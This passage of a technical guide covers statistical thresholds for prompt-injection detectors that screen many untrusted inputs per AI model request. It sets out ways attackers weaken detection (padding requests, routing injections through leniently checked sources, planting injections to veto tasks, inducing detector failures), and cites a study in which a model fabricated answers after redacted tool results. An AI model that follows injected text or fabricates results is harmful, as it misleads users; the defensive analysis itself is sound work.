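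This objection matters little when one input in twenty contains an injection. The exact rule in that case is the average of likelihood ratios, and for a good detector the smallest p-value dominates that average. Suppose the share of injected inputs with a p-value of x or less is x^0.023, which gives 90% at x = 0.01, as in the running example. The likelihood ratio of a p-value is 0.023 × x^(−0.977), and the average for the first request in the table is 3.9. For the second it is 0.43, which is evidence *against* a single injection, because a detector this good would usually give an injected document a p-value far below 0.05.

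### When inputs resemble each other

Fisher's method gives such a tiny result for ten p-values of 0.05 only because it assumes they are independent. If the ten inputs were so similar that they always got the same p-value, all ten would be at or below 0.05 in one benign request out of twenty, but Fisher's method would give a chance of seven in a million. The geometric-mean rule uses the same product of p-values without assuming independence, and gives 0.14.

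Documents retrieved by one query are especially likely to cause clustered false alarms, because the search engine selects them for what they have in common. *Confidently Wrong* reports that ProtectAI v2, at the threshold where it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, flagged 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Twenty harmless documents that share such words could easily get low p-values together, and Fisher's method would count them as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

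The noisy-OR and the average of likelihood ratios have the same weakness because both formulas come from multiplying probabilities as if the inputs were independent. Bonferroni doesn't require independence, but its p-values must be valid for the inputs being tested. If the benign sample contains only ordinary mail, the p-values for security documents will be too low, and Bonferroni will also raise too many false alarms.

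P-values computed from the same benign sample are also slightly dependent. If the sample happens to contain few high scores, every new input looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculated that Fisher's method, set for 5% false alarms, would produce 20.5% false alarms when there are three times as many new inputs as benign scores. They give a correction, but an assistant would rarely need it, since their formula gives an uncorrected rate of 5.1% for 20 inputs and 1,999 benign scores.

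Simes's method still works under this shared-sample dependence, as follows from a result Bates and colleagues prove about a related procedure. The Cauchy test is an approximation that works best for very small p-values, although the title of its original paper, cited in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020), mentions "arbitrary dependency structures". Either method could be useful to a builder who wants to catch single injections and still notice when many inputs look odd.

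When several detectors check the same input, it is reasonable to average their p-values before applying Bonferroni across the inputs. The detectors all process the same text, and in simulations by Vovk and Wang, the ordinary and geometric means were more powerful than Bonferroni when the tests used much the same data. Bonferroni performed best when the tests were nearly independent.

### Evidence from neighbouring problems

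No published study appears to have tested noisy-OR, likelihood-ratio averaging or p-value combination for merging an injection detector's results across the inputs of one request. These methods are mathematically sound when their assumptions hold, but nobody has shown how often real requests satisfy those assumptions.

Two studies address fairly similar problems. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses Fisher's method and others to merge several scores for whether one input differs from a model's training data, which resembles running several detectors on one document. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses conformal methods to detect new sources of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. Its stream consists entirely of attacks, whereas an assistant has to find a rare attack among harmless documents.

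Of the untested rules, Bonferroni is the easiest to adopt. It needs only detector scores on benign text of the right kinds, and an application that already uses the worst-of rule only has to make its threshold depend on the number of inputs.

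## Setting thresholds for untrusted content

In the running example, a threshold that flags 1% of single inputs interrupts 18.2% of benign requests. With the Bonferroni correction, the builder first decides what share of benign requests the system may interrupt, then chooses a single-input threshold that keeps false alarms within that limit.

If the builder sets the limit α at 1%, an employee who makes 50 requests a day would still get a false alarm about every other day.

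### From the request to the input

Setting the worst-of rule's false-alarm rate for independent errors, 1 − (1 − p)^N, equal to α and solving for p gives the *Šidák correction*:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives the same formula for the windows of a long document. Bonferroni's version is p = α/N. For α = 1% and N = 20, Šidák allows 0.0502% per input and Bonferroni 0.05%. Bonferroni is the better default because it allows almost as much error per input and holds even when the errors are dependent.

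A correction of this kind is needed even when the threshold for single inputs has a formal guarantee. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, warns that its guarantee for one document does not cover screening many.

The correction lowers the detection rate, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose that benign and injected scores, perhaps after conversion to log-odds, follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation but different averages. A threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average. If it also catches 90% of injections, the injected average is 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, or 3.61 above the benign average. A threshold that flags only 0.05% of benign inputs is 3.29 standard deviations above the benign average. The injected average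 is only 0.32 standard deviations above this threshold, so the detector catches 62% of injections.

The table shows what the same detector catches if the builder tolerates more false alarms on requests with 20 inputs.

| Benign requests flagged (α) | Šidák rate per input | Bonferroni rate per input | Injected inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.050% | 0.05% | 62% |
| 5% | 0.256% | 0.25% | 79% |
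| 10% | 0.525% | 0.5% | 85% |

Real detectors may lose more than this. Under the normal model, Jacob and colleagues' result at a 1% false-positive rate implies that their detector would catch 75% of injections at a 0.05% false-positive rate, but it caught 47.5%.

The losses are even larger on unfamiliar text. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model caught 74% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on data like its training set. On a separate injection benchmark, it caught 10% at the same false-positive rate, 29% at 5% and 45% at 10%. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples from several benchmarks. At 1% false positives, the best caught 12.5% of attacks and the worst 0.9%. A builder whose detector performs like that would gain little from any threshold and should look for a better detector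 first.

### How many benign examples it takes

To use Bonferroni, the builder has to find the score that only 0.05% of benign inputs reach. Since n benign scores can't give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), a p-value of α/N is possible only if

n + 1 ≥ N/α.

In the running example, N/α is 20/0.01 = 2,000, so the builder needs at least 1,999 benign inputs. With 100 inputs per request, the minimum is 9,999.

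With the minimum sample size, the threshold is just above the highest benign score, so one unusual document can change it a lot. The method keeps the false-positive rate at 0.05% on average over possible samples, but a particular sample has about a 5% chance of giving a true rate of 0.15% or more. With ten times as many inputs, the threshold is just above the tenth-highest score, and the true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.08%.

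*SearchInject* (2026) sets a threshold for pages retrieved by a search system so that at most 0.5% of the clean results in a calibration set are removed. A page that several queries return counts several times, so the set contains less information than its size suggests. The detector caught 80.4% of the attackers' pages in the set, but the paper warns that its method does not guarantee the 0.5% limit on new data. Even if the limit held, a request that retrieves 20 clean pages would lose at least one of them up to 9.5% of the time, assuming independent errors.

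The benign sample must also resemble live traffic. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used the p-value method to set thresholds for phishing detectors, using a sample of 2,000 legitimate emails. It notes that emails known to be legitimate are not a random selection. If a builder collects only texts that an earlier filter passed, for example, the sample will lack the harmless texts that score highest. The new threshold will be too low and cause too many false alarms.

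Very small error rates are especially sensitive to such gaps. Suppose one benign document in a hundred is of a kind missing from the sample, and the detector flags every such document. The false-positive rate per input rises from 0.05% to 1.05%, and the worst-of rule again flags 19% of benign requests. Bista and colleagues recommend matching the sample's mix of text types to the mix in use, and collecting and scoring a new sample whenever the detector changes. Builders who use a hosted detector therefore need to know when the provider updates it.

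### Scores with too few values

A threshold can separate two texts only if their scores differ. When many benign texts share the highest score, a low false-positive rate may be impossible unless the detector flags almost nothing.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, a retrained version of the detector DeFuse scored 4.5% of benign tool outputs at 0.9999 or higher. The target false-positive rate was 1%, but the closest threshold that stayed below that rate flagged only 0.10% of benign outputs. At that threshold, 25.8% of attacks on the agent succeeded, compared with 34.3% without any defence. Allowing 5% false positives reduced attack success to 3.0%.

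Language models that state a probability in words use few distinct values, which limits the choice of threshold. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely each email was to be phishing, and it used only ten different values across almost 40,000 emails. With an ordinary threshold aimed at 1% false positives, it caught 88.7% of the phishing and spam and flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails. To keep false positives below 1%, the p-value method had to use a threshold so high that it flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of the phishing and spam.

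Averaging three answers per email, each sampled with some randomness, gave 105 different values, and GPT-4o caught 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But three calls for each of twenty inputs could be expensive, and the running example needs a false-positive rate ten times lower, 0.05%. With an ordinary classifier, it's worth checking whether the software rounds its scores, because the unrounded values may separate texts that look tied.

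### Calibrating on whole requests

A more direct method skips the formulas and treats each benign request as one example:

1. Collect complete benign requests from the application.
2. Run the detector exactly as the live system will, including any windows, and record the highest score in each request.
3. Sort these highest scores and set the threshold so that a share α of them exceed it.

With 999 requests and α = 1%, the builder sets the threshold just above the tenth-highest value. If live benign requests come from the same mix as the sample, the p-value guarantee applies to whole requests, so the builder doesn't have to divide α by N.

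The minimum sample is 99 requests. At 20 inputs per request, that is 1,980 inputs, almost the same amount of text as Bonferroni needs. Even with 999 requests, the true false-positive rate has about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.6%.

The advantage of using the highest scores is that they already reflect the correlations between inputs. In the extreme case, the detector errs on either all 20 inputs of a benign request or none of them. Bonferroni would still set the false-positive rate at 0.05% per input, so the system would flag only 0.05% of benign requests and, on the normal model, catch 62% of injected inputs. A threshold based on the highest scores would allow a rate of 1% per input and catch 90%. Real requests are somewhere between this case and independence.

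Bonferroni is more convenient when the builder has plenty of benign documents but few complete requests, as is likely before launch. It also needs no new data when the number of inputs changes. A reasonable plan is to launch with Bonferroni, record the highest score of each request, and recalibrate once someone has checked enough requests.

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* recommends a similar start for single prompts. Its service scores prompts from 1 to 99, and *low* scores mean a likely injection. Developers begin with a rule that logs prompts scoring below, say, 40 without blocking them. They then review the logged prompts, adjust the cut-off and switch to blocking. The method above requires logging unflagged requests too, because the sample would otherwise contain only requests with suspicious scores.

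### Requests of different sizes

A single threshold set on all requests together gives the right false-alarm rate on average, but requests with many inputs get more than their share of the false alarms. The alternative is to raise the threshold as the number of inputs grows. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the normal model and independent errors. The fixed threshold flags 0.05% of benign inputs, and the size-dependent one uses the Bonferroni correction with α = 1%.

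| Untrusted inputs | Fixed: benign requests flagged | Fixed: injected inputs caught | Size-dependent: benign requests flagged | Size-dependent: injected inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 62% | 1% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 62% | 1% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 62% | 1% | 62% |
| 100 | 5% | 62% | 1% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 62% | 1% | 26% |

The size-dependent threshold looks fairer. It catches far more injections in small requests, and someone who summarises a hundred emails gets no more false alarms than someone who summarises five.

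But it gives attackers a way to weaken the check. Suppose an assistant reads all 20 emails that arrived today, and one contains an injection. If the attacker also sends 80 harmless emails, the count rises to 100 and the chance of catching the injection falls from 62% to 46%. Under a fixed threshold, the same 80 emails would cause more false alarms but wouldn't help the injection get through.

The count that sets the threshold should therefore include only inputs that outsiders can't add, such as files the user selected by hand. For everything else, the builder can use a fixed maximum. An assistant that never reads more than 20 emails per request can divide by 20 every time, even when it reads only three. This reduces detection somewhat on small requests, but an attacker can't change the divisor.

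Thresholds that depend on document length have the same weakness. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* recommends them for DeFuse but notes that the attacker controls how much harmless text surrounds an injection. An attacker could pad a short email to raise its threshold. Capping the length of outside text the assistant accepts would limit how far the threshold could be raised.

### Different thresholds for different sources

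The user's prompt, an internal file and a page from the open web differ in who can write them and in how the detector scores them. Prompts consist largely of instructions, which would be suspicious in a supplier's invoice. *PIShield* reports that no single threshold kept both false alarms and misses low for the detectors AttentionTracker and TaskTracker on all of its datasets.

The builder can divide α among the inputs, equally or unequally. By Bonferroni's inequality, the system flags at most a fraction α of benign requests if the inputs' false-positive rates add up to no more than α.

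Suppose the 20 inputs are one prompt, nine internal files and ten web pages, and each web page is ten times as likely to contain an injection as the prompt or any one file. The table compares dividing a 1% budget equally with giving each web page nine times the share of each other input.

| Source | Inputs | Equal: rate per input | Equal: injections caught | Weighted: rate per input | Weighted: injections caught |
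|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 0.05% | 62% | 0.01% | 46% |
| Internal files | 9 | 0.05% | 62% | 0.01% | 46% |
| Web pages | 10 | 0.05% | 62% | 0.09% | 69% |

Both divisions add up to 1%. The weighted one is the natural choice for an assistant that reads the web, because it allows more false alarms on the inputs that outsiders can write. But it improves detection only modestly, from 62% to 67% when averaged over where attacks come from.

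An attacker who notices the difference can avoid the web pages and send injections through internal files instead. The system then catches 46% of them, 16 percentage points fewer than with equal rates. Equal rates are therefore safer if attackers can easily change their route and the detector works equally well on every source, but unequal rates make sense when outsiders have no practical way into the favoured source.

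The label has to describe who could have written the text, not where it is stored. If an employee saves a supplier's attachment in a shared folder, the file is stored internally, but its text still comes from an outsider. An assistant that applied the internal threshold would give the supplier's text the most lenient check. The same applies to text that the user pastes into the prompt.

There is also a reason not to be stricter with web pages. They are more varied than a company's own files and probably cause more false alarms at the same threshold. Suppose a threshold flags 0.05% of benign internal files but 0.5% of benign web pages. Ten benign web pages would then have up to a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, five times the whole false-alarm budget. To bring the rate for web pages down to 0.05%, the builder would have to raise the threshold for them. On the normal model, if injected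 web pages score like other injections, the detector would then catch only 35% of them.

The source that most deserves suspicion can therefore end up with the highest threshold. The builder can give that source more of the false-alarm budget, use a detector that works better on that kind of text, or restrict what the assistant may do after reading it. Lowering the threshold without counting the extra false alarms against the budget only hides the problem.

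For some kinds of text, no threshold helps. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested the scanner LLM Guard, which uses ProtectAI v2, on a mixture of real injections and harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. LLM Guard caught none of the injections at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.3% of them at a rate of 5%. A company's security team would need a different detector, because its documents resemble those harmless prompts.

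Separate thresholds also need more data, since each source requires its own benign sample. In the weighted division, the web threshold needs at least 1,111 benign pages, and the internal threshold needs 9,999 benign files because its allowed false-alarm rate is lower. The method of highest scores can avoid this. The builder converts each score to a p-value within its source, divides it by that source's share of the budget, and records the smallest result in each benign request. A single cut-off on these values then controls the false-alarm rate for the whole request, although small samples still make the lowest p-values coarse.

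Builders can also require a second warning sign. Cloudflare suggests combining a suspicious injection score with signs that the request came from a bot, which reduces false alarms. This may suit direct attacks by automated senders, but it would miss most indirect injections, because the person sending the request is usually a genuine user.

### How many alarms are real

The right value of α depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 contains an injection, only about 0.5% of the requests flagged at the original threshold are real attacks. After the correction, the worst-of rule flags 1% of benign requests and 63% of injected ones, so about 6% of flagged requests are real attacks. The correction loses almost a third of the detections but removes about 95% of the false alarms.

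Security researchers know this problem from network intrusion detection. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about the alarms.

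He concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. Based on studies of people who monitor industrial plants, he thought most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. By that standard, 6% is still poor. To make about half the alarms real in the running example, the builder would have to lower α to about 0.03%. On the normal model, the detector would then catch only about 29% of attacks, and Bonferroni would need a sample of about 67,000 benign inputs.

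This standard matters most if a person has to investigate every alarm. Many more false alarms may be tolerable if each one only causes the system to leave one email out of a summary.

### Weighing the two errors

Costs make the comparison explicit. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a benign request, c_FN the cost of missing an attack, and P the probability that a request contains an injection. Flagging the request costs (1 − P) × c_FP on average, and letting it pass costs P × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

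P > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The formula assumes that correct decisions incur no loss and that flagging an attack prevents the harm. Lan and colleagues use illustrative losses of 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed attack, which means flagging any request whose probability of being an attack is above 1/101, or about 1%.

With those costs, stopping requests at the original threshold does more harm than good, because only 0.5% of flagged requests are attacks. The corrected threshold raises that share to 6%, but this average includes requests with extremely high scores. Under the normal model, a request whose highest score is just over the corrected threshold has about a 1.1% chance of being an attack. The limit of 1% false alarms is therefore almost exactly right for these costs and this base rate.

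The next table gives the totals for 10,000 requests, ten of which contain an injection. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Benign requests flagged (α) | Attacks caught | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 6.3 | 100 | 470 | 3,800 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 500 | 700 | 2,500 |
| 18.2% | 9.2 | 1,820 | 1,900 | 2,600 |

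If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the original threshold is worse than having no detector. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the original threshold is better than the 1% limit, and a 5% limit is slightly better than both. More interruptions are probably acceptable for an assistant that can transfer money than for one that only writes summaries.

The base rate matters as much as the costs. If only one request in 100,000 contained an injection and a miss cost 100, the 10,000 requests would contain 0.1 attacks on average, so doing nothing would cost 10. The 1% limit would cost about 100 in false alarms alone. However, the detector may be part of the reason the base rate is low, since attackers have more reason to try if they learn that nobody is checking.

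Both numbers are hard to know, so it helps to repeat the calculation with several plausible values. If the same α is best or nearly best each time, the uncertainty doesn't matter much.

Comparing the detector's score directly with 1/101, without using the table, works only if the score is a well-calibrated probability. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed at a threshold of 0.5 had an average score of 0.011 before temperature scaling and 0.287 after it. Rescaling the same detector's scores could therefore move many texts across a 1% cut-off. It is safer to base the decision on error rates measured at each candidate threshold.

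Choosing the threshold only to avoid misses doesn't work either. Lan and colleagues did this for GPT-5.5, which reviewed uncertain cases. On the calibration data, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks at the chosen threshold but flagged 98.6% of the benign texts.

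## What to do when an input is flagged or a verdict is missing

A flag has no effect until the builder attaches an action to it. The system can stop the request, drop the flagged input, ask a person, or continue without the tools that can cause harm.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the request | The whole task | Requests in which the detector flags nothing |
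| Drop the flagged input | One document, and sometimes a correct answer | Any injection the detector misses, even if it catches others |
| Ask a person | Time and attention | Injections that the person approves or the detector misses |
| Restrict the tools | Any part of the task that needs those tools | The content of the answer |

By default, some products only report or log flagged inputs, which doesn't protect anyone by itself. Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender* only reports suspicious tool results until the developer turns on blocking. ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection* can deny a tool call or hold it for approval, but by default it only logs the call.

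### Stopping the request

Stopping is the safest response to a correct flag, because the assistant then doesn't act on anything in the request, including injections the detector missed. In the running example, stopping on every flag also blocks 18.2% of benign requests.

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a ProtectAI detector to a GPT-4o agent and aborted the task whenever the detector flagged a tool output. This cut the attack success rate from 48% to about 8%, but it also reduced the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed the user's task from 50% to 21%.

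These completion figures make stopping look worse than it is. AgentDojo's injections are in outputs that the task needs, so a correct flag ends the task as a false one does, and a perfect detector would have scored close to zero. False alarms on clean tasks are a better measure of the harm from stopping. They were a serious problem for this detector in Liu's replay, but some newer detectors blocked none of the clean tasks.

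Later runs show the same pattern under attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), agents with the detector completed 17% to 32% of attacked tasks, depending on the model. Agents that instead used a defence that repeats the user's prompt after each tool call completed 29% to 70%. The paper also found a flaw in AgentDojo. In at least one task, the injection overwrites information the agent needs to pay a bill, so the agent could not complete the task even if a defence removed the injection.

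### Dropping the flagged input

In the running example, dropping flagged inputs removes 20 × 1% = 0.2 benign inputs per request on average. How much this matters depends on how many of the inputs the task needs. Dropping spoils 1% of benign requests if the answer depends on one particular document, and 4.9% if it depends on five. If the user wants the total of twenty invoices, dropping spoils 18.2% of benign requests, the same share as stopping would, but the user gets a wrong total instead of an error message.

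*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the text an agent needs for its actions from the text it merely comes across. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to request money from friends who haven't paid for a dinner. The agent looks up past transactions and finds a dinner payment from Stephen and a parking payment from William. The application could drop William's entry without harm, but if it silently dropped Stephen's, the agent could ask him to pay twice.

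The example also shows why a tool output can be too large a unit to drop. An inbox search returns emails from many senders, and dropping the whole result because of one email would remove the others too. Wang and colleagues divide such outputs into segments that each have one owner. An application that scores and drops these segments separately loses much less.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) removes even less. Its rules keep the data that comes before any text addressing the agent about its task, and replace that text with a placeholder. This preserves more of a useful document, but it relies on finding where the injection starts, and the assistant will still read any part of the injection that remains.

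When the application removes content, it should tell the assistant that something is missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what Gemini 2.5 Flash does when a tool doesn't return the value the user asked for. The prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's result. The model gave dishonest answers 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", and never when the tool reported an error.

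Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it invents a value, repeats the unusable one as if it were real, or gives a false reason for refusing. The 45.3% may therefore include answers that repeat "[REDACTED]", which would mislead few users. The comparison is still a good reason to return a dropped input as an explicit error. Pydantic at least replaces a rejected tool result with a visible message.

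A short instruction to state whether retrieval had succeeded before answering also cut the model's dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% across all types of failure. But the experiment withheld the only source of the answer, whereas an assistant that has lost one email out of twenty can still write a summary that looks complete. The application should therefore list the omitted documents itself instead of relying on the model to mention them.

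### Asking a person or restricting the tools

Asking a person avoids losing a benign task, but it doesn't scale well. With 1,000 benign requests a day, the running example would generate about 182 unnecessary questions, which would take about six hours to answer at two minutes each. If the builder raises the threshold so that only 1% of benign requests are flagged, this falls to ten questions and 20 minutes.

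The person asked to approve an action needs to see the flagged passage, where it came from and what the assistant is about to do. A prompt like "This document may be unsafe. Continue?" gives them no basis for a decision, and people who see it often will probably learn to click "yes". If the task runs overnight, asking for approval effectively stops it until morning.

Restricting the assistant's tools lets it finish many tasks without asking anyone. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a version in which the model chose its tools before reading any untrusted text and could use no others. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time, about as rarely as with the detector, but the agent completed 56% of attacked tasks. Many of the user tasks only required reading data, while the attacker needed to send or change something.

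This defence fails if the task's own tools are enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. It also fails if the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need. And if the agent keeps its context between tasks, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait for a later task with the right tools.

It is safer to start every request that contains untrusted text without the dangerous tools and enable only those the task clearly requires. If the tools were removed only after a flag, they would remain available for the 10% of injections that the detector misses. A flag can still disable any tools that were enabled for the task. If one request in ten needs such a tool, false alarms would interfere with about 1.8% of benign requests instead of 18.2%.

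OpenAI's *Prompt injection detection* describes a finer version, which compares each tool call with the user's goal before the call runs. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the check allows the weather lookup but blocks a transfer of $1,000 to an unknown recipient.

Restricting tools doesn't protect the answer. An instruction in a hotel listing to recommend that hotel can work without any tools. *SPILLWAY* also notes that a model that has read an injection may keep following the injected instructions and ignore the user's task, even if the system blocks every harmful action. The user is then safe but gets nothing useful. If a flag arrives after the model has read the input, the application should restart the task without that input.

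### Several injections in one request

The choice of action also determines which error grows with the number of injections. Suppose m inputs contain injections and the detector catches each independently with probability t. This ignores false alarms on benign inputs.

If any flag stops the request, the attack gets through only when the detector misses all m injections:

P(attack gets through) = (1 − t)^m.

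If the system drops flagged inputs and continues, it keeps every injection out only when the detector catches all m. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

P(attack gets through) = 1 − t^m.

If the detector catches 90% of injections (t = 90%) and five inputs contain one (m = 5), stopping when any input is flagged lets an injection reach the model 0.001% of the time, while dropping only the flagged inputs lets at least one through 41% of the time. With a single injection, both figures are 10%. Extra injections make the detector more likely to flag at least one, which is enough to stop the attack if the system stops on any flag. They also make it more likely to miss at least one, which then reaches the model if the system only drops flagged inputs. An injection that reaches the model must still fool it to succeed.

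Detections are not independent if the injections are near-identical. Most detectors give identical text the same score, so they catch either all five copies of an injection or none, and the attack gets through 10% of the time under either action. In practice, the text around each copy differs and shifts the scores somewhat, so the result falls between this case and independence.

Trying several wordings of an injection at once works poorly against a system that stops on any flag but well against one that drops flagged inputs, because only one wording has to get past the detector. A test that plants five copies of one injection would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of dropping flagged inputs.

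### Every source gets a veto

If one flag stops the request, anyone who can write one of the inputs can block the task. Suppose a company asks its assistant to compare bids from twenty suppliers, and one supplier, expecting to lose, includes a well-known injection in its bid. The detector correctly flags that bid, which stops the request, so the company gets no comparison.

When a flag stops the request, an attacker can block it just by writing something that gets a high detector score. This is easier than an ordinary injection because the attacker wants to be detected and doesn't have to fool the model. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to make agents abandon their tasks with texts such as swear words and a request to solve a CAPTCHA, but these worked no better than their ordinary injection. Microsoft lists commands that make a model unusable as a class of document attack, but under a stop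 rule almost any recognisable injection has that effect.

Dropping only the flagged input largely removes an attacker's power to block the whole decision. A supplier that plants an injection in its own bid now excludes only that bid, so it has little reason to try. But an attacker who can write part of someone else's document can still get the whole document removed. A hotel owner might post an obvious injection in the comments under a critical review so that an assistant comparing hotels never reads the review. Scoring the comments separately from the review prevents this.

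### Dropping at one threshold and stopping at another

A builder can use two thresholds to combine the limited disruption of dropping an input with some of the protection of stopping the request. The system drops any input whose score reaches the lower threshold and stops the request if any score reaches the higher one. A very high score is strong evidence that someone is attacking the request, which makes it more likely that other inputs contain injections the detector missed.

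In the running example, if the lower threshold flags 1% of benign inputs and the higher one flags 0.05%, the system stops 1% of benign requests and drops about 0.2 inputs from the average request. Under the normal model used earlier to set thresholds, an injected input reaches the higher threshold 62% of the time, falls between the two 28% of the time, and falls below both 10% of the time.

An attack gets through if no injection reaches the higher threshold and at least one falls below the lower one. For m injections, the chance of this is 0.38^m − 0.28^m, again assuming independent errors and ignoring false alarms.

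| Injected inputs | Stop on any flag | Drop flagged inputs | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 0.6% |

The policy doesn't help against a single injection, but when there are several, it removes most of the extra risk that comes from dropping inputs. It stops about one eighteenth as many benign requests as the worst-of rule. If the injections are all copies of one text, the figure is 10% however many there are.

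Suppose the employee wants a summary of the week's correspondence about a supplier's contract, and the lower threshold is 0.60 and the higher one 0.95. Of the 20 inputs, 18 score below 0.60, a newsletter scores 0.71 and the contract scores 0.66. No score reaches 0.95, so the request continues. The assistant doesn't need the newsletter, so the application drops it and mentions this in the answer.

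The contract also exceeds the lower threshold, but a summary without it would be nearly useless. The application should therefore show the employee the suspicious passage and ask whether to include the contract. It can identify inputs that are essential to the task by checking, for example, whether the user selected the file or named it in the prompt.

If the newsletter had scored 0.98, the request would have stopped. A saboteur can therefore still veto a request by aiming for the highest possible score. To limit the damage, the application can offer to restart the request without anything from the newsletter's sender and without tools that send or change data. The user then faces a delay instead of losing the task. Any injection still hidden in the other inputs is also less dangerous, because the assistant can no longer act on it.

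### Missing verdicts

Sometimes the detector returns nothing, because a call times out, the service is down or the text is in a format that the software can't process. If each call fails 0.5% of the time and failures are independent, the share of 20-input requests with at least one missing verdict is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

*Treating the missing verdict as a flag* is the cautious option. Under the worst-of rule, it raises the share of benign requests stopped from 18.2% to 26.0%. The increase is larger if the builder has set the threshold to stop only 1% of benign requests. The share then rises to 10.4%, and nine out of ten stops are due to missing verdicts rather than the content of the inputs.

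If detector failures occur at random, ignoring a missing verdict and passing the input to the assistant lowers the chance of catching an injected input only from 90% to 89.6%. But if an attacker finds a file format or length that makes the detector fail, every injection in that form gets through.

*Retrying* solves most random failures. If the second attempt is independent of the first, both fail for only 0.0025% of inputs, which leaves about one request in 2,000 with a missing verdict. Retrying doesn't help if the text itself causes the failure, and during an outage it only adds delay.

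*Withholding only the affected input* loses an average of 0.1 inputs per request without a retry and almost none with one. Someone who deliberately makes the detector fail only gets their own text withheld. The best default is therefore to retry once or twice, then withhold the input and tell the user. If the task can't be done without that input, the application should ask the user how to proceed. If most verdicts are missing, it should stop, because too little input remains to work with.

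According to *Azure Prompt Shields*, the any-guardrail library takes the cautious option when it can't parse a response from Microsoft's service. It marks the request invalid and gives it a score of 1.0, the same as a detected attack, so a two-threshold policy would stop the request. The library also sets a "parse_failure" marker, which the application should check first so that it can retry and avoid logging technical faults as attacks.

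If the application sends all the documents in one call, only 0.5% of requests have a missing verdict, but those requests have no verdicts at all. Withholding the affected inputs would leave the assistant with nothing to read, so if a retry fails, the application can send the documents in separate calls to find out whether one of them is causing the problem.

A system that treats missing information as evidence against an input can flag many genuine inputs, as some software that checks academic references does. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether such software can detect references made up by a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lookup tools flagged 43.1% of genuine references, about 3.4 times as many as it did without the tools. Kim and colleagues found that models with lookup tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Each database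 covers only part of the literature, so a genuine paper is often missing from one of them.

In effect, these checkers applied a worst-of rule to the databases, counting a missing record as a flag. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all the databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person. A failed detector call is even weaker evidence than a missing record, because the detector hasn't examined the text.

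*HALLMARK* also shows that treating a missing verdict as innocent lowers the detection rate. Kim and colleagues' own checker reached no decision on 14% of references. It caught 82.0% of the made-up references when they counted the undecided ones as genuine, and 99.2% when they left them out. An injection detector that often returns no verdict could likewise have an excellent published detection rate and still let many attacks through.

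Failures can also occur almost entirely in the cases that matter. In another of Kim and colleagues' tests, connection errors with the model DeepSeek-R1 affected 151 of 448 references, including all 148 made-up ones. An outage during one batch could explain this, but random failures could not. A builder should therefore record missing verdicts by source and file type. If most come from one sender's attachments, it is better to withhold those attachments than to rerun the detector on them.

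## Testing the merged decision

A user keeps or loses a whole task, so a test of the merged decision needs complete requests, and each request should count once.

### Building matched requests

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect complete benign requests, each with its real number and mix of inputs.
2. Copy each request and plant an injection in one input without changing anything else.
3. Put some of the pairs in a calibration set and the rest in a test set.
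4. Choose the thresholds on the calibration set, for example from the highest score in each benign request, and then leave them alone.
5. Run the test set through the whole system, including the windows, the retries and the action that follows a flag.
6. Report the FPR and the detection rate by request size and by source.

To assemble realistic test requests before launch, the builder can record everything the assistant reads while staff carry out typical tasks. Drawing twenty documents at random from a company's files would mix unrelated subjects, so false alarms would not cluster as they do in real use. Such a test could easily miss a problem like the earlier one, in which the assistant was useless to the security team.

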